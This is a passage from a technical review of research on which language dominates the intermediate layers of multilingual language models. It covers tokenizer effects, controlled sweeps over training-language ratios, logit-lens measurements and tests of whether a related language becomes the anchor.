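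The tokenizer can change a model's intermediate layers as well as a probe's score. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) describes bilingual models that differ only in their tokenizer. All four tokenizers had about 64,000 entries, but they covered 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages, which left different amounts of room for the second language. Two languages are aligned when a sentence's hidden state is closer to that of its translation than to those of other sentences. The English–German models reached a set level of alignment at layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer and at layer 13 with the 419-language one.

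Across the bilingual models, languages with more vocabulary entries were better aligned with English over the early and middle layers, and the logit lens could decode factual answers at earlier layers. These experiments measured alignment rather than dominance, but they show that averaging over a fixed range of layers may give a different result just because the vocabulary changed.

Data quality and quantity probably vary with language share, as vocabularies do. A team building a Japanese model has more reason to filter its Japanese text carefully than Meta had when building Llama-2. Llama-2 was also trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as the LLM-jp model from the 2024 study. Either difference could affect how much English appears in the intermediate layers.

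Comparing successive models from one developer doesn't isolate the effect of language share either. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the intermediate layers of Qwen1.5. Lim and colleagues found English leading in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model they tested, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports many Chinese tokens inside Qwen-3. The tasks and model sizes differed, and the developers have not published a language breakdown that would let us plot these results against share. Researchers also classify Qwen 2.5 differently, with Kim and Lee counting it as Chinese-inclusive and Lim and colleagues describing it as trained primarily in English.

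### What a defensible comparison would need

A sounder comparison would treat each family of models as one observation. It would include only base models trained from scratch, with a language mix that is public or that outsiders can reconstruct. The prompts and answers would be in languages other than English and the model's specialised language, preferably unrelated to both. For each model, the researcher would calculate the ratio of English dominance to the specialised language's dominance and compare it with the ratio of the two languages' shares of the pretraining data.

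Four models in Zhong and colleagues' study meet the conditions on training and disclosure, but their language shares are unevenly spread. On the simple model's logarithmic scale, English's lead in share is 6.80 in Llama-2, 0.70 in Jais, 0.04 in Lucie and −0.06 in LLM-jp-3. Because three of these values are close to zero, the slope of any fitted line would depend almost entirely on Llama-2. PLaMo-13b, whose training data is 12% Japanese, would help fill the gap between Llama-2 and the other three, since its value is about 2.0 if the rest of its data is English.

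With so few models, it isn't realistic to adjust statistically for their other differences. A regression with an intercept and terms for share, model size and vocabulary size has four coefficients, so it can fit four models perfectly even if share has no effect. Bayazit and colleagues could test up to 12 models only by using substitutes for share, and they concluded that multilingual ability alone doesn't predict the pattern across layers.

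A ranking is safer than a fitted curve here. If share had no effect, four independent families would still rank in exactly the order of their shares 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time, and three would do so 1 time in 6. Lucie and LLM-jp-3 have such similar ratios that their order means little, so the four models in the table provide an amount of evidence closer to that of three.

Even if ranking models by a language's share of pretraining data gave the same order as ranking them by its dominance, the cause could be another factor that rises with share. A researcher can reduce the tokenizer's influence by using only words that are a single token in both languages in every model, and can limit the effect of size by choosing models of about 7 billion parameters. Data quality is harder to control for because no standard measure allows a fair comparison between one developer's Japanese text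 and another's Arabic.

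## Training small models with different language ratios

Several groups have trained models from scratch, changing only the proportions of the languages and keeping the data sources, tokenizer and model size the same. They mostly used small models, since a sweep over proportions takes many training runs. They measured prediction error, test scores or shared internal features, but not latent language. Their experiments are therefore more useful for designing a sweep than for choosing between the hypotheses.

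### What to hold fixed

Changing a language's share of the training data always changes something else too. Suppose a model trains on 50 billion tokens of English and 50 billion of Spanish. Raising English to 90% of the same total means cutting Spanish to 10 billion tokens, and the model may then learn Spanish badly. Keeping all the Spanish means adding 400 billion tokens of English, which makes the training run five times as long. Either side effect could change the probe results.

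One solution is to vary the two amounts independently. The table below shows the English share in nine possible runs.

| | 10 billion Spanish | 30 billion Spanish | 90 billion Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion English | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 30 billion English | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 90 billion English | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The three 50% runs test whether the amount of text matters as well as the share. If only share matters, English should be equally dominant in all three, although the largest run has nine times as much text as the smallest. The table also contains three pairs of runs with the shares swapped, which can be used to estimate any built-in advantage for English.

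These nine runs include no shares between 25% and 75% except 50%. A sweep needs extra runs at shares such as 45% and 55%, where a threshold at 50% and a steep smooth curve differ most.

It also needs repeated runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and often the order of the data. In the earlier worked example, the threshold and the steep curve were 12 percentage points apart at 45%. If dominance varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the gap is easy to see. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the standard error rises to 8.7 points, so three runs aren't enough to detect it.

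All runs should share a tokenizer so that any tokenization inequality between the languages stays constant across the sweep and affects the intercept more than the slope. Even the balanced tokenizer that Harrasse and colleagues trained, with 119,547 entries, averaged 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. They attribute the difference to the structure of Arabic words, since the languages had received fair shares of the vocabulary.

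### A baseline for chance differences

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers, to find out whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. Each bilingual model learned English and one of eight other languages (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German) in alternating blocks of equal size. All the models used Meta's Llama-3.2 tokenizer.

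A bilingual model can differ from an English-only model because it was trained on less English, for longer, or on different documents. To separate these explanations, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each bilingual model with two kinds of English-only model. The first was trained on the same amount of English, about 49 million tokens, and so for half as long. The second was trained for as long as the bilingual model, and so on twice as much English. The researchers made each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with no documents in common.

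Models with different starting weights end up with different coordinate systems, so their hidden states aren't directly comparable. The team found the rotation that best matched the two models on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where each model placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white against red. The disagreement score is the average difference between the two placements.

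The baseline was the average disagreement in contextual hidden states between pairs of English-only models that differed only in their random seed. It was 2.26 for the shorter runs and 3.20 for the longer ones. The table shows how far the median bilingual model exceeded this baseline.

| What the two models have in common | Baseline | Excess, same documents | Excess, separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|
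| Amount of English | 2.26 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3.20 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Two English-only models disagree with each other almost as much as a bilingual model disagrees with an English-only one. When the models are trained on equal amounts of English, adding a second language increases disagreement by only 7–8% over the English-only baseline, or about one standard deviation of the baseline comparisons (0.18).

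The better evidence for a real effect is that all eight languages scored above the baseline in all four comparisons. However, each set of eight appears to share one English-only reference model. If that model is unusual, it would raise all eight scores at once. The baseline comes from only three pairs of models, and each bilingual condition has a single seed.

The equal-English comparison also shows that matching only total training can be misleading. With the same documents, the excess was 0.53 when only total training matched, but 0.16 when the amount of English matched. Some of that gap may come from the higher baseline of the longer runs, but in the first comparison the English-only model had also seen twice as much English.

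The differences were largest in the middle layers on average, so a second language probably changes the part of the model where researchers look for an anchor. But every bilingual model was trained on a 50:50 mix, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of different ratios. The score also measures how two models arrange English concepts, not whether a French sentence passes through a state close to English.

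### Five languages at four English shares

Harrasse and colleagues trained four 12-layer models of 177.6 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese web text. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each model's data, and the other four languages split the rest equally. A fifth model had no English and 25% of each of the other languages. They also trained four smaller 4-layer models on children's stories translated into all five languages.

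To study the models' internal features, the researchers used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the feed-forward block in each layer, the part that processes each token separately. It has thousands of features, but only a few are active for any one token. Each feature belongs to one layer and helps reconstruct the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then see which texts activate a feature and guess what it represents. The transcoders were trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so that English would not get more features simply because it had more examples.

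They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If p(L) is the fraction of a feature's active text sequences that are in language L, then

score = −(sum of p(L) × ln p(L) over the five languages) / ln 5

The score is 0 for a feature that responds to one language and 1 for a feature that responds equally to all five. These examples show what it does and doesn't capture:

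| Where the feature is active | Score |
|---|---|
| French only | 0 |
| Half French, half English | 0.43 |
| 60% English, 10% in each other language | 0.76 |
| 60% Chinese, 10% in each other language | 0.76 |
| 20% in each language | 1 |

In all four mixtures, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. In the 4-layer models, all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size, so a sweep with very shallow models could miss an anchor that deeper models would have.

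This is good evidence that a model can develop shared middle layers without English and without any language in the majority. But it doesn't show which language lies closest to the shared states, because the score doesn't distinguish features that favour English from those that favour Chinese. A feature with a score of 1 might respond equally to "flower", "fleur" and 花, yet still push the hidden state towards the output vector for "flower".

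Another part of the study used a method that could check this. To study how fine-tuning changes the way models assemble words from fragments, the team multiplied features by the output matrix to see which tokens each feature made more likely. Doing the same for the shared middle-layer features in all four mixtures, and counting how often the top token was English, would come much closer to measuring dominance.

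### More English also means less of everything else

Harrasse and colleagues report that every mixture contained 3.55 billion tokens of training text. Multiplying this total by a language's share gives the number of tokens in that language.

| English share | English tokens | Tokens in each other language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.71 billion | 0.71 billion | 1 |
| 50% | 1.78 billion | 0.44 billion | 4 |
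| 70% | 2.49 billion | 0.27 billion | 9.3 |
| 90% | 3.20 billion | 0.09 billion | 36 |

From the first row to the last, the amount of English data grows 4.5-fold and the amount in each other language shrinks to an eighth, so either could cause a change in the model. For example, with only 90 million tokens of French, a model may not learn enough French to develop separate features for it, and may reuse English ones.

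The absolute amounts are also uncertain. The paper's training steps, batch size and text length multiply to about 900 billion tokens, not 3.55 billion. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ratios in the table, but it matters when comparing these models with others by length of training.

Harrasse and colleagues asked the models to complete a sentence about the opposite of "men". In most languages, the answer depended on a group of features related to men and women. In Arabic, this group was missing at 90% English but present at 50%. When the researchers added the missing features to the model's hidden state, it gave the right Arabic answer. The difference between the mixtures may reflect the amount of Arabic data rather than a threshold in English's share. Because the total amount of training data was fixed, Arabic had only 0.09 billion tokens in the 90% English mixture, compared with 0.44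 billion in the 50% mixture.

Two more runs would help distinguish between the explanations. The table below shows the English share in those runs and the two existing ones.

| | 0.71 billion tokens of each other language | 0.09 billion tokens of each other language |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 billion English | 20% (exists) | 67% |
| 3.20 billion English | 53% | 90% (exists) |

If the Arabic features depend on the amount of Arabic, they should appear in both runs on the left and in neither run on the right. If English's share suppresses them, they are most likely to appear at 20% English and least likely at 90%, with the new runs in between.

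Even when each language made up 20% of the training data, English prompts activated the task-related features more strongly than prompts in other languages did. Data share can't explain this advantage. Harrasse and colleagues link it partly to tokenization, since words split into several tokens had weaker connections to these features. The source of the text could also contribute, because they drew on two web collections, FineWeb2 and the English-language OpenWebText. In terms of the simple model, this suggests that English may have an intercept above zero, though they measured feature strength rather than dominance.

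### An overlap figure that doesn't match its definition

The result closest to a dose-response curve is the overlap between language-specific features. Harrasse and colleagues report that about 77% of the features specific to another language were also specific to English in the model trained on 20% English, compared with 84% in the model trained on 90% English. They interpret the increase as a sign that more English in the training data pulls the other languages towards English.

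The definition in the February 2026 version of the paper can't produce these numbers. It counts a feature as specific to a language if the feature is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the text sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature specific to both French and English would therefore need exactly half of the sequences that activate it to be in French and the other half in English, with none in Arabic, Chinese or German. Hardly any features will meet that condition, so the overlap should be close to zero.

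The results also conflict with each other. Harrasse and colleagues find that most of the frequently active features in the 20% model belong mainly to one language, which fits the printed definition but not an overlap of 77%.

The code may use a different rule, such as counting a feature as French if it is active in at least half of all French sequences. A feature active in most sequences of every language would then count for all five, so large overlaps would be unsurprising. But the rise from 77% to 84% would then mean something else, perhaps only that more features were active in most text. The code is public, so checking it could settle this. Until someone does, the two percentages are not evidence for any of the hypotheses.

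The figures pool the features of all 12 layers. Language-specific features are mostly in the early and late layers, where the model processes its input and prepares its output. Even if the figures are right, the overlap could rise in those layers without any change in the intermediate ones.

The figures would also count against the idea that English is a natural centre. In the model trained on 20% English, the other languages overlapped with one another by about 89% on average, 12 points more than with English. At 90% English, the gap had almost closed. This would fit a positive slope with a negative intercept, meaning that English starts at a disadvantage that shrinks as its share rises, whereas it had an advantage in the antonym task.

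### Two copies of English

Schäfer and colleagues used the cloned languages described earlier, which differ only in their tokens, whereas real languages also differ in grammar, vocabulary and text quality. They trained their standard model, which had 12 layers and 85 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary), on 1.2 billion tokens of books.

The model mostly did not learn that the two copies were the same language when it was trained on equal amounts of each. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, was 26.1 for both copies, slightly worse than the 25.3 reached by a model trained on one copy alone, with half as much text.

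This changed when the split was unequal. When one copy made up 90% of the data, the rarer copy had a perplexity of 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained only on the same small amount of text. The rarer copy did as well as if it had twice as much data. With ten copies, increasing one copy's share from 10% to 50% also improved performance on the other nine, even though each of their shares fell from 10% to 5.6%.

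The model's hidden states changed too. The table gives the cosine similarity between the states for the same sentence in both copies, and between the states for the English and French versions of a sentence. English and French had separate vocabularies in these runs.

| Languages | Split | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | 50/50 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
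| Two copies of English | 90/10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| English and French | 50/50 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| English and French | 90/10 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

With the copies, imbalance brought the two sets of states much closer together at every depth. It also raised the similarity between the weight updates for matching sentences from 0.07 to 0.53, so learning from one copy was more likely to help with the other.

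This is the clearest experimental evidence that the proportions of two languages can affect how a model represents them. It is consistent with the idea that rarer languages reuse structure learned from a common one. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show whether the rare copy's states moved towards the common copy's or both moved somewhere new.

Applying the logit lens to the ten-copy model could answer that question. While the model reads text in one of the rare copies, the lens can be used to compare the probabilities of the right word in the other nine. The common copy has nine times the share of each rare one, so if dominance is proportional to share, it should get 9/(9 + 8), or 53%, of their combined probability. If share has no effect, it should get 1/9, or 11%.

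### The effect is weaker for English and French

The English–French rows in the table hardly change between the two splits. The similarity between weight updates rose only from 0.04 to 0.05 with separate vocabularies, and fell from 0.17 to 0.14 when the two languages shared tokens. Schäfer and colleagues found no evidence that imbalance brings real languages closer together inside the model.

The rarer language benefited from the common one, but only a little. With separate vocabularies, French at 10% did as well as if it had 1.05 times its actual data, and with a shared vocabulary, 1.27 times. When the shares were swapped, the figures for English at 10% were 1.10 and 1.33. The benefit was similar in both directions, which suggests that English had no great advantage as the larger language in these runs.

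With copies of English, longer training increased the benefit to the rarer copy, but with English and French, it reduced the benefit and eventually turned it into a small loss. Larger models benefited more in both cases. A sweep with one model size and one training length could therefore give a slope that doesn't hold for other models and might even have the wrong sign.

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models of this size may rely on surface features of a language more than on meaning. Copies of English share those features, while English and French don't. If they are right, the anchor effects in Llama-2 may depend on abilities that such small models lack, and finding that a language's dominance doesn't change with its share of the data in small models wouldn't rule out that it does in a large one.

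Some runs changed the split between two copies of English halfway through training. In one, the model saw only the first copy and then only the second, so each made up 50% of the training data overall. By the end, the model's perplexity on the first copy was above one billion, meaning it could effectively no longer predict that copy. In another run, the split went from 90/10 to 10/90. Each copy again made up half of the data overall, but the perplexities were 26.5 and 24.4, close to those of a constant even split.

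A small amount of continued exposure therefore made a very large difference. The complete switch is an extreme case, because the copies shared no tokens, and a model learns to give almost no probability to tokens it never sees. Still, the result is a good reason not to describe a continued-pretraining model by lifetime share alone. Swallow's final training stage kept 10% English, while ChineseLLaMA2's had none.

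### English from 0% to 100% in larger models

Foroutan and colleagues tested the widest range of English shares, using 24-layer models with 1.1 billion parameters and 28-layer models with 3 billion. Prediction error on non-English text began to rise at about 40% English when they fixed the total amount of training text, but stayed nearly flat up to 60% when they fixed the amount of non-English text.

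With 60% English, the fixed-total model had 40 billion tokens for the other 29 languages, or about 1.4 billion each on average. At the same share, the other model had 90 billion, or about 3.1 billion each, along with 135 billion tokens of English. This comparison suggests that a shortage of non-English text caused the bend at 40%, since the bend disappeared when the other languages had more text. The Arabic result from Harrasse and colleagues lacks a comparison of this kind.

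The same check would be essential for dominance. If English became an anchor at around 40% in the fixed-total runs, the result would seem to support the threshold hypothesis. But if the jump disappeared in the runs with more non-English text, the threshold would depend on the amount of text rather than English's share.

English test scores rose steadily with English's share in both designs. Non-English scores did not drop even where prediction error was rising, so those scores alone would not have revealed the bend. Neither test scores nor prediction error shows which language the intermediate layers are closest to, because a model could predict French equally well whether or not its intermediate states resemble those for English.

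These models would suit a latent-language probe well because they are much larger than the models in the other ratio experiments, share a tokenizer with 131,000 entries, and cover 30 languages, many of which could serve as inputs and outputs in a test for English. The model with no English would show how much English a probe detects when the training data contains almost none. The data would still contain a little, since web pages in other languages always include some English. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 0.001% to 1.2% of documents in their corpus, depending on the language, mixed substantial English with another language.

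The sweep is a limited test of dominance because the main runs spread the non-English text over 29 languages, none of which has a large share. English could lead at a share of 20% simply because no other language has more. A separate set of runs, which used Russian as the large language, is more relevant to whether a related language can become the anchor.

Computing time is the main obstacle to repeating the sweep with more seeds and ratios. Each 1.1-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on 88 GPUs for every 100 billion tokens, or 1,320 GPU-hours. The 3-billion-parameter models took about 4,600 GPU-hours. Schäfer and colleagues trained their standard model in six hours on a single consumer GPU. Training seven ratios with three seeds each would take 126 hours on that GPU, but nearly 28,000 GPU-hours for 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each.

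### The missing measurement

A limited search of recent preprints found no study that trained models on a range of language ratios and then probed which language dominates their intermediate layers. The closest is *OpenSeal* (2026), which describes building a language model for Southeast Asia. The paper applies the logit lens to two 7-billion-parameter models at several points during training. One model was trained only on parallel text, which pairs passages with their translations, and the other on multilingual text.

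In a Chinese fill-in-the-blank task, both models showed the familiar sequence, in which neither language had meaningful probability below layer 20, English clearly led around layer 24, and Chinese led in deeper layers. The models differed in how the shift to Chinese developed during training, especially around layer 30. This is evidence that the English phase can persist when the type of training data changes. The comparison can't show how much English's dominance changes with its share of the data, because it covers two kinds of data rather than a range of language ratios.

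The quickest way to fill the gap would be to probe the models that Harrasse and colleagues have released, including the one trained without English. A researcher could give them fill-in-the-blank prompts in Chinese and use the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the English, German, French and Arabic words for the answer in the intermediate layers. Chinese is not closely related to any of these four languages, and its different script rules out shared spelling.

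The table shows the simple model's predictions for English's dominance, with no intercept and no effect of relatedness. As before, a language above the threshold gets 20 times the weight of one below it.

| English share | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Threshold at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 57% | 84% | 87% |
| 70% | 25% | 76% | 97% | 87% |
| 90% | 25% | 92% | 100% | 87% |

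The four existing models should be enough to tell whether share has a strong effect. They would be less useful for finding a threshold, because most of the rise happens between 20% and 50%, where there are no runs. Training two more models, at 30% and 40%, would help more than adding test words. None of the existing models was trained on a mix that includes English but has more of another language, so they can't separate the effect of share from any advantage English has regardless of its share.

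The models may also be too small to do the task. If a model never gets the right answer at its final layer, as happened with Llama-2 on Estonian, we can learn little from its intermediate layers about how it reaches one. The test should therefore use words that every model in the set predicts correctly.

The text used to fit a learned lens can also change which top tokens it gives. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares lenses fitted on English text with otherwise identical lenses fitted on Chinese text. On the same hidden states of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1–10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts.

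Every lens in a ratio sweep should use the same fitting text, with equal amounts of each language. If each lens were fitted on its model's own training mix, the model with 90% English would get a lens fitted mostly on English, and the model with 20% English would get a balanced one. English could then appear to become more dominant as its share rose, even if the hidden states were no closer to English.

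## Testing whether a related language becomes the anchor

A test of whether a related language becomes the anchor requires an input language with little pretraining data, a related language with more, and an unrelated language with the most.

Suppose a model's training data is 60% English, 20% Russian and 1% Ukrainian, with the rest spread over many languages. A researcher has the model translate Ukrainian words into Thai, which is unrelated to the other three and has its own script, and measures how dominant English and Russian are in the intermediate layers. English should be more dominant if only the share of training data matters, whereas Russian should be if the anchor is a well-represented language related to Ukrainian.

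Russian might dominate for reasons that have nothing to do with Ukrainian, so the researcher also needs to test input in Afrikaans, a small language related to English, and Tamil, which is related to neither English nor Russian. If relatedness matters, Russian's dominance should be highest with Ukrainian input and lowest with Afrikaans. Translating from Thai into the same three languages would test whether the output language has a similar effect.

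Low English dominance on a small language may mean only that the model understands the language poorly, so the researcher has to check that a related language becomes more dominant as English becomes less so. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Aya-23 reached the right concept in its later layers, in any language except the source. The model did so for about 85% of Spanish words but only 25% of words in Telugu, which it doesn't officially support. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also reports that Telugu hidden states resemble English ones less than Chinese or Russian hidden states do.

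### Family, script and shared vocabulary

Two languages can be related by descent from a common ancestor, which is what linguists mean by a language family. They can also share a script, or share words because one borrowed from the other. These often go together, but not always:

| Pair | Family | Script | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian and Russian | Same | Same | Many |
| Polish and Russian | Same | Different | Many, but in different letters |
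| Kazakh and Russian | Different | Same | Mostly borrowed |
| Chinese and Japanese | Different | Partly shared | Many, through borrowing |
| Chinese and Korean | Different | Different | Many, through borrowing |

*Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) shows how easy it is to mistake a shared script for a shared language family. It pairs small languages with larger ones that it describes as belonging to the same family, including Urdu with Arabic. Those two share a script, but Urdu belongs to the same branch of Indo-European as Hindi, while Arabic is a Semitic language. The paper also reports that the languages in each pair share very different proportions of their tokens, from about 20% for Spanish and Catalan, which are close relatives, to over 90% for Hindi and Marathi. Part of that gap may come from the tokenizer. If it splits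 Hindi and Marathi into very short pieces, the two languages will share most of them just because they use the same script.

If Russian leads when the input is Ukrainian, each kind of relatedness suggests a different cause. The model may produce similar hidden states for the two languages because their grammar and word meanings are similar. The hidden state may also retain traces of Cyrillic tokens, which the probe associates with Russian. Or the two languages may spell the word the same way.

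Polish and Kazakh inputs would help separate the effects of language family and script. Serbian would be even better because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so a researcher could test the same word in each. If Russian leads only when the word is in Cyrillic, script is the more likely cause. But the model may have been trained on more Serbian in one script than in the other, so the researcher should first check that it translates both versions equally well.

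To isolate the effect of shared vocabulary, we can divide the test words for a single language pair by whether the two languages share them. "Book" is книга in both Ukrainian and Russian, but "pencil" is олівець in Ukrainian and карандаш in Russian. If Russian leads for "book" but not for "pencil", shared spelling is enough to explain the result. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how translation develops during training, similarly groups the model's translations by how many tokens they share with the source word, and tracks the probability of each concept's name in nine languages.

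### Translating between English, French, Chinese and Japanese

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this test, using Swallow-13B and LLM-jp-3-13B. Each prompt gave four example translations and then a new word. The team tried all 16 combinations of English, French, Chinese and Japanese as source and target, including four in which the model only had to repeat a word. They used the logit lens to measure the probability of the English and Japanese words from layer 15 onwards.

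In one example, the models had to translate the French word "préparation" into Chinese (准备). Llama-2's intermediate layers favoured the start of the English word "preparation", LLM-jp-3's favoured the Japanese word 準備, and Swallow's showed both.

Across all the combinations, Japanese became more probable in the later intermediate layers as the target changed from English to French, Chinese and then Japanese. Changing the source in the same order made Japanese more probable in earlier layers. In LLM-jp-3, a language similar to the source tended to peak first, followed by one similar to the target and then the target. Swallow used English and Japanese together throughout.

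ChineseLLaMA2 and Baichuan-2 showed the same effect with the roles of Chinese and Japanese reversed, so it isn't specific to Japanese. Zhong and colleagues plot these results as curves with confidence bands but don't give numbers for the size of the effect.

For the Japanese-specialised models, 12 of the 16 source-target combinations can't be used to identify an anchor because they include English or Japanese. The other four are French to Chinese, Chinese to French, and repeating a word in either language. With only these four, it is hard to separate the effects of source and target. For example, changing the source while keeping French as the target means comparing translation from Chinese with the easier task of repeating a French word.

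Adding Arabic would solve this problem if the models handle it well enough. Comparing French-to-Arabic with Chinese-to-Arabic translation would isolate the effect of the source language, and reversing both translation directions would isolate the effect of the target language.

### Chinese and Japanese share characters

Chinese and Japanese belong to different language families, so the experiment provides little evidence about common descent. It tests the influence of shared characters and borrowed vocabulary, either of which could affect the probe as well as the model.

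The Chinese and Japanese test words are never identical, but they can share characters, as 音乐 and 音楽 ("music") do. Suppose a hidden state points towards the Chinese word, and the logit lens gives the shared first character a probability of 0.6. Given that character, the model then assigns a probability of 0.8 to 乐 and 0.1 to 楽.

| Word | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 音乐 | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
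| Japanese, 音楽 | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 |
| English, "music" | One token | 0.02 |

Japanese scores three times as high as English, although the model favours Chinese throughout. The overlap between Chinese and Japanese could also explain where the Japanese score rises. Traces of a Chinese input would raise it in earlier layers, and preparation for a Chinese output would raise it in later ones.

The word 準備 is also ambiguous because it is both Japanese and the traditional Chinese spelling of 准备. In LLM-jp-3 it is more likely to be Japanese, since the model was trained on far more Japanese than Chinese. This would be less certain in a model trained on a lot of traditional Chinese.

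A stricter test would use only word pairs that share no characters, such as Chinese 信 and Japanese 手紙 for "letter". If Japanese still became more probable than English when the input or output was Chinese, shared characters would not explain the result.

### What the Aya-23 study measured

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* claims that Aya-23 activates related languages during translation. The study compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. For each task, the researchers plotted the logit lens probability of the answer in 13 languages at every layer and used the area under each language's curve to measure how active it was overall.

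The evidence for related languages comes mainly from Japanese tokens that appeared during English-to-Chinese translation, which can't be used to test whether English is an anchor. Some of these tokens may also be traditional Chinese, since Aya-23 supports both traditional and simplified Chinese. For example, Japanese and traditional Chinese both write "cloud" as 雲, while simplified Chinese uses 云. The researchers acknowledge that some overlap between Chinese and Japanese probably remains in their data.

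In the same task, Japanese stayed stable in the final layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese, while English declined. This is another reason to suspect shared characters, since Chinese tokens could match Japanese words. The model seems unlikely to rely on Japanese itself, because Llama-2's data contained very little of it.

The study's statistical tests don't show whether a related language becomes the anchor. They compare models, but an effect of relatedness would appear as a difference between tasks within one model. For example, Japanese should be more active in Aya-23 when the target is Chinese than when it is Dutch. The researchers also name only seven of the eight languages in which Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 differed significantly (German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian), and they don't say how large the differences were.

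The researchers do give effect sizes for a separate analysis of neurons, the individual units inside each layer, on sentences that mix two languages. In Aya-23, the neurons most characteristic of these mixtures overlapped by 19.7% for French with Italian, 17.5% for French with English and 8.9% for French with Spanish. Overlap therefore did not consistently follow language family, since Spanish is a Romance language like French and English is not. The overlap was 41.1% for Chinese with Korean but only 20.7% for Chinese with Japanese, although Japanese, unlike Korean as it is normally written, shares characters with Chinese. Most of these neurons were in the last five layers, so the analysis provides little evidence about the intermediate ones.

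### The languages of intermediate answers

Bafna and colleagues identified the language of each correct answer that appeared before the final layers. They had Aya-23-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They decoded each of the last ten layers with the logit lens and looked up the output in a list of translations. The models usually switched to the target language in the last few layers, so the team examined the language mix up to the fourth-last layer.

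English accounted for 30.7% of the correct intermediate answers in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama-3.1. Most of the others were in languages with plenty of training data. In one Hindi-to-Turkish example, the intermediate output combined the Korean word for "animal" with the Turkish plural ending "lar", although Korean is not known to be related to either language.

The mix looked much the same whatever the target language was, which is evidence against a strong effect of relatedness on the output side. Marathi, for example, is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, and both models support Hindi but not Marathi. If the anchor were a well-represented relative of the target, Hindi should have been much more common when the target was Marathi.

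The evidence against relatedness is weaker on the input side. Bafna and colleagues averaged over the three source languages when they compared targets, which would hide an effect of the source. Their instructions were always in English, which may have reduced the differences between tasks. They also judged the similarity of the mixes from a plot and didn't test it statistically.

The word list could also undercount a related language, because a language with few listed translations scores lower even if the model uses it often. The list averaged 12.9 translations per word for Russian and 7.5 for English, but only 1.4 for Catalan and 1 for Chinese. However, this bias is the same for every target, so it can't explain why changing the target made so little difference.

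Qian and Scherrer studied very similar languages in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the combined probability of common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Because English was the input, these high probabilities don't show that it is an anchor. Across their tests, characters found in only one of several closely related languages began to stand out only at layer 24. Nynorsk and Bokmål, the more common written form, share an alphabet, so a test based on distinctive characters would not detect any influence from Bokmål.

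The logit lens may also miss a related language that the representation probe can detect. Bayazit and colleagues found that, even in the most multilingual models they tested, one language that was neither English nor a task language could score higher on the representation probe than the task language. Almost all of Apertus's pivots were to languages other than English, so it would be a good model for checking whether these languages are related to the input language.

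### English or Russian as the large language

Foroutan and colleagues used controlled training runs to test whether a large language helps its relatives more than English does. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on several smaller languages plus English, Russian, or equal amounts of both. In each case, they varied the large languages' total share of the data.

English and Russian worked about equally well up to a 50% share. At 60% and above, Russian gave slightly lower prediction error on the smaller languages. Using both languages gave the lowest error overall. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that similarity to a large language matters more when a small language has very little text of its own.

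The smaller languages could help separate family from script:

| | Slavic, like Russian | Not Slavic |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic script | Ukrainian, Belarusian, Serbian, Macedonian, Bulgarian | Tajik, Uzbek, Kyrgyz, Kazakh, Mongolian |
| Latin script | Polish, Czech, Slovak | None |

The main results give one average for Slavic languages and another for languages in Cyrillic script instead of using this division, and most of the Slavic languages are in both groups. The paper's text also counts Mongolian as Slavic, although its language table puts it in a different family. Comparing Polish, Czech and Slovak with the five non-Slavic Cyrillic languages would be more informative, and Turkish could fill the empty cell. Foroutan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that interference between languages depends mainly on script, not family.

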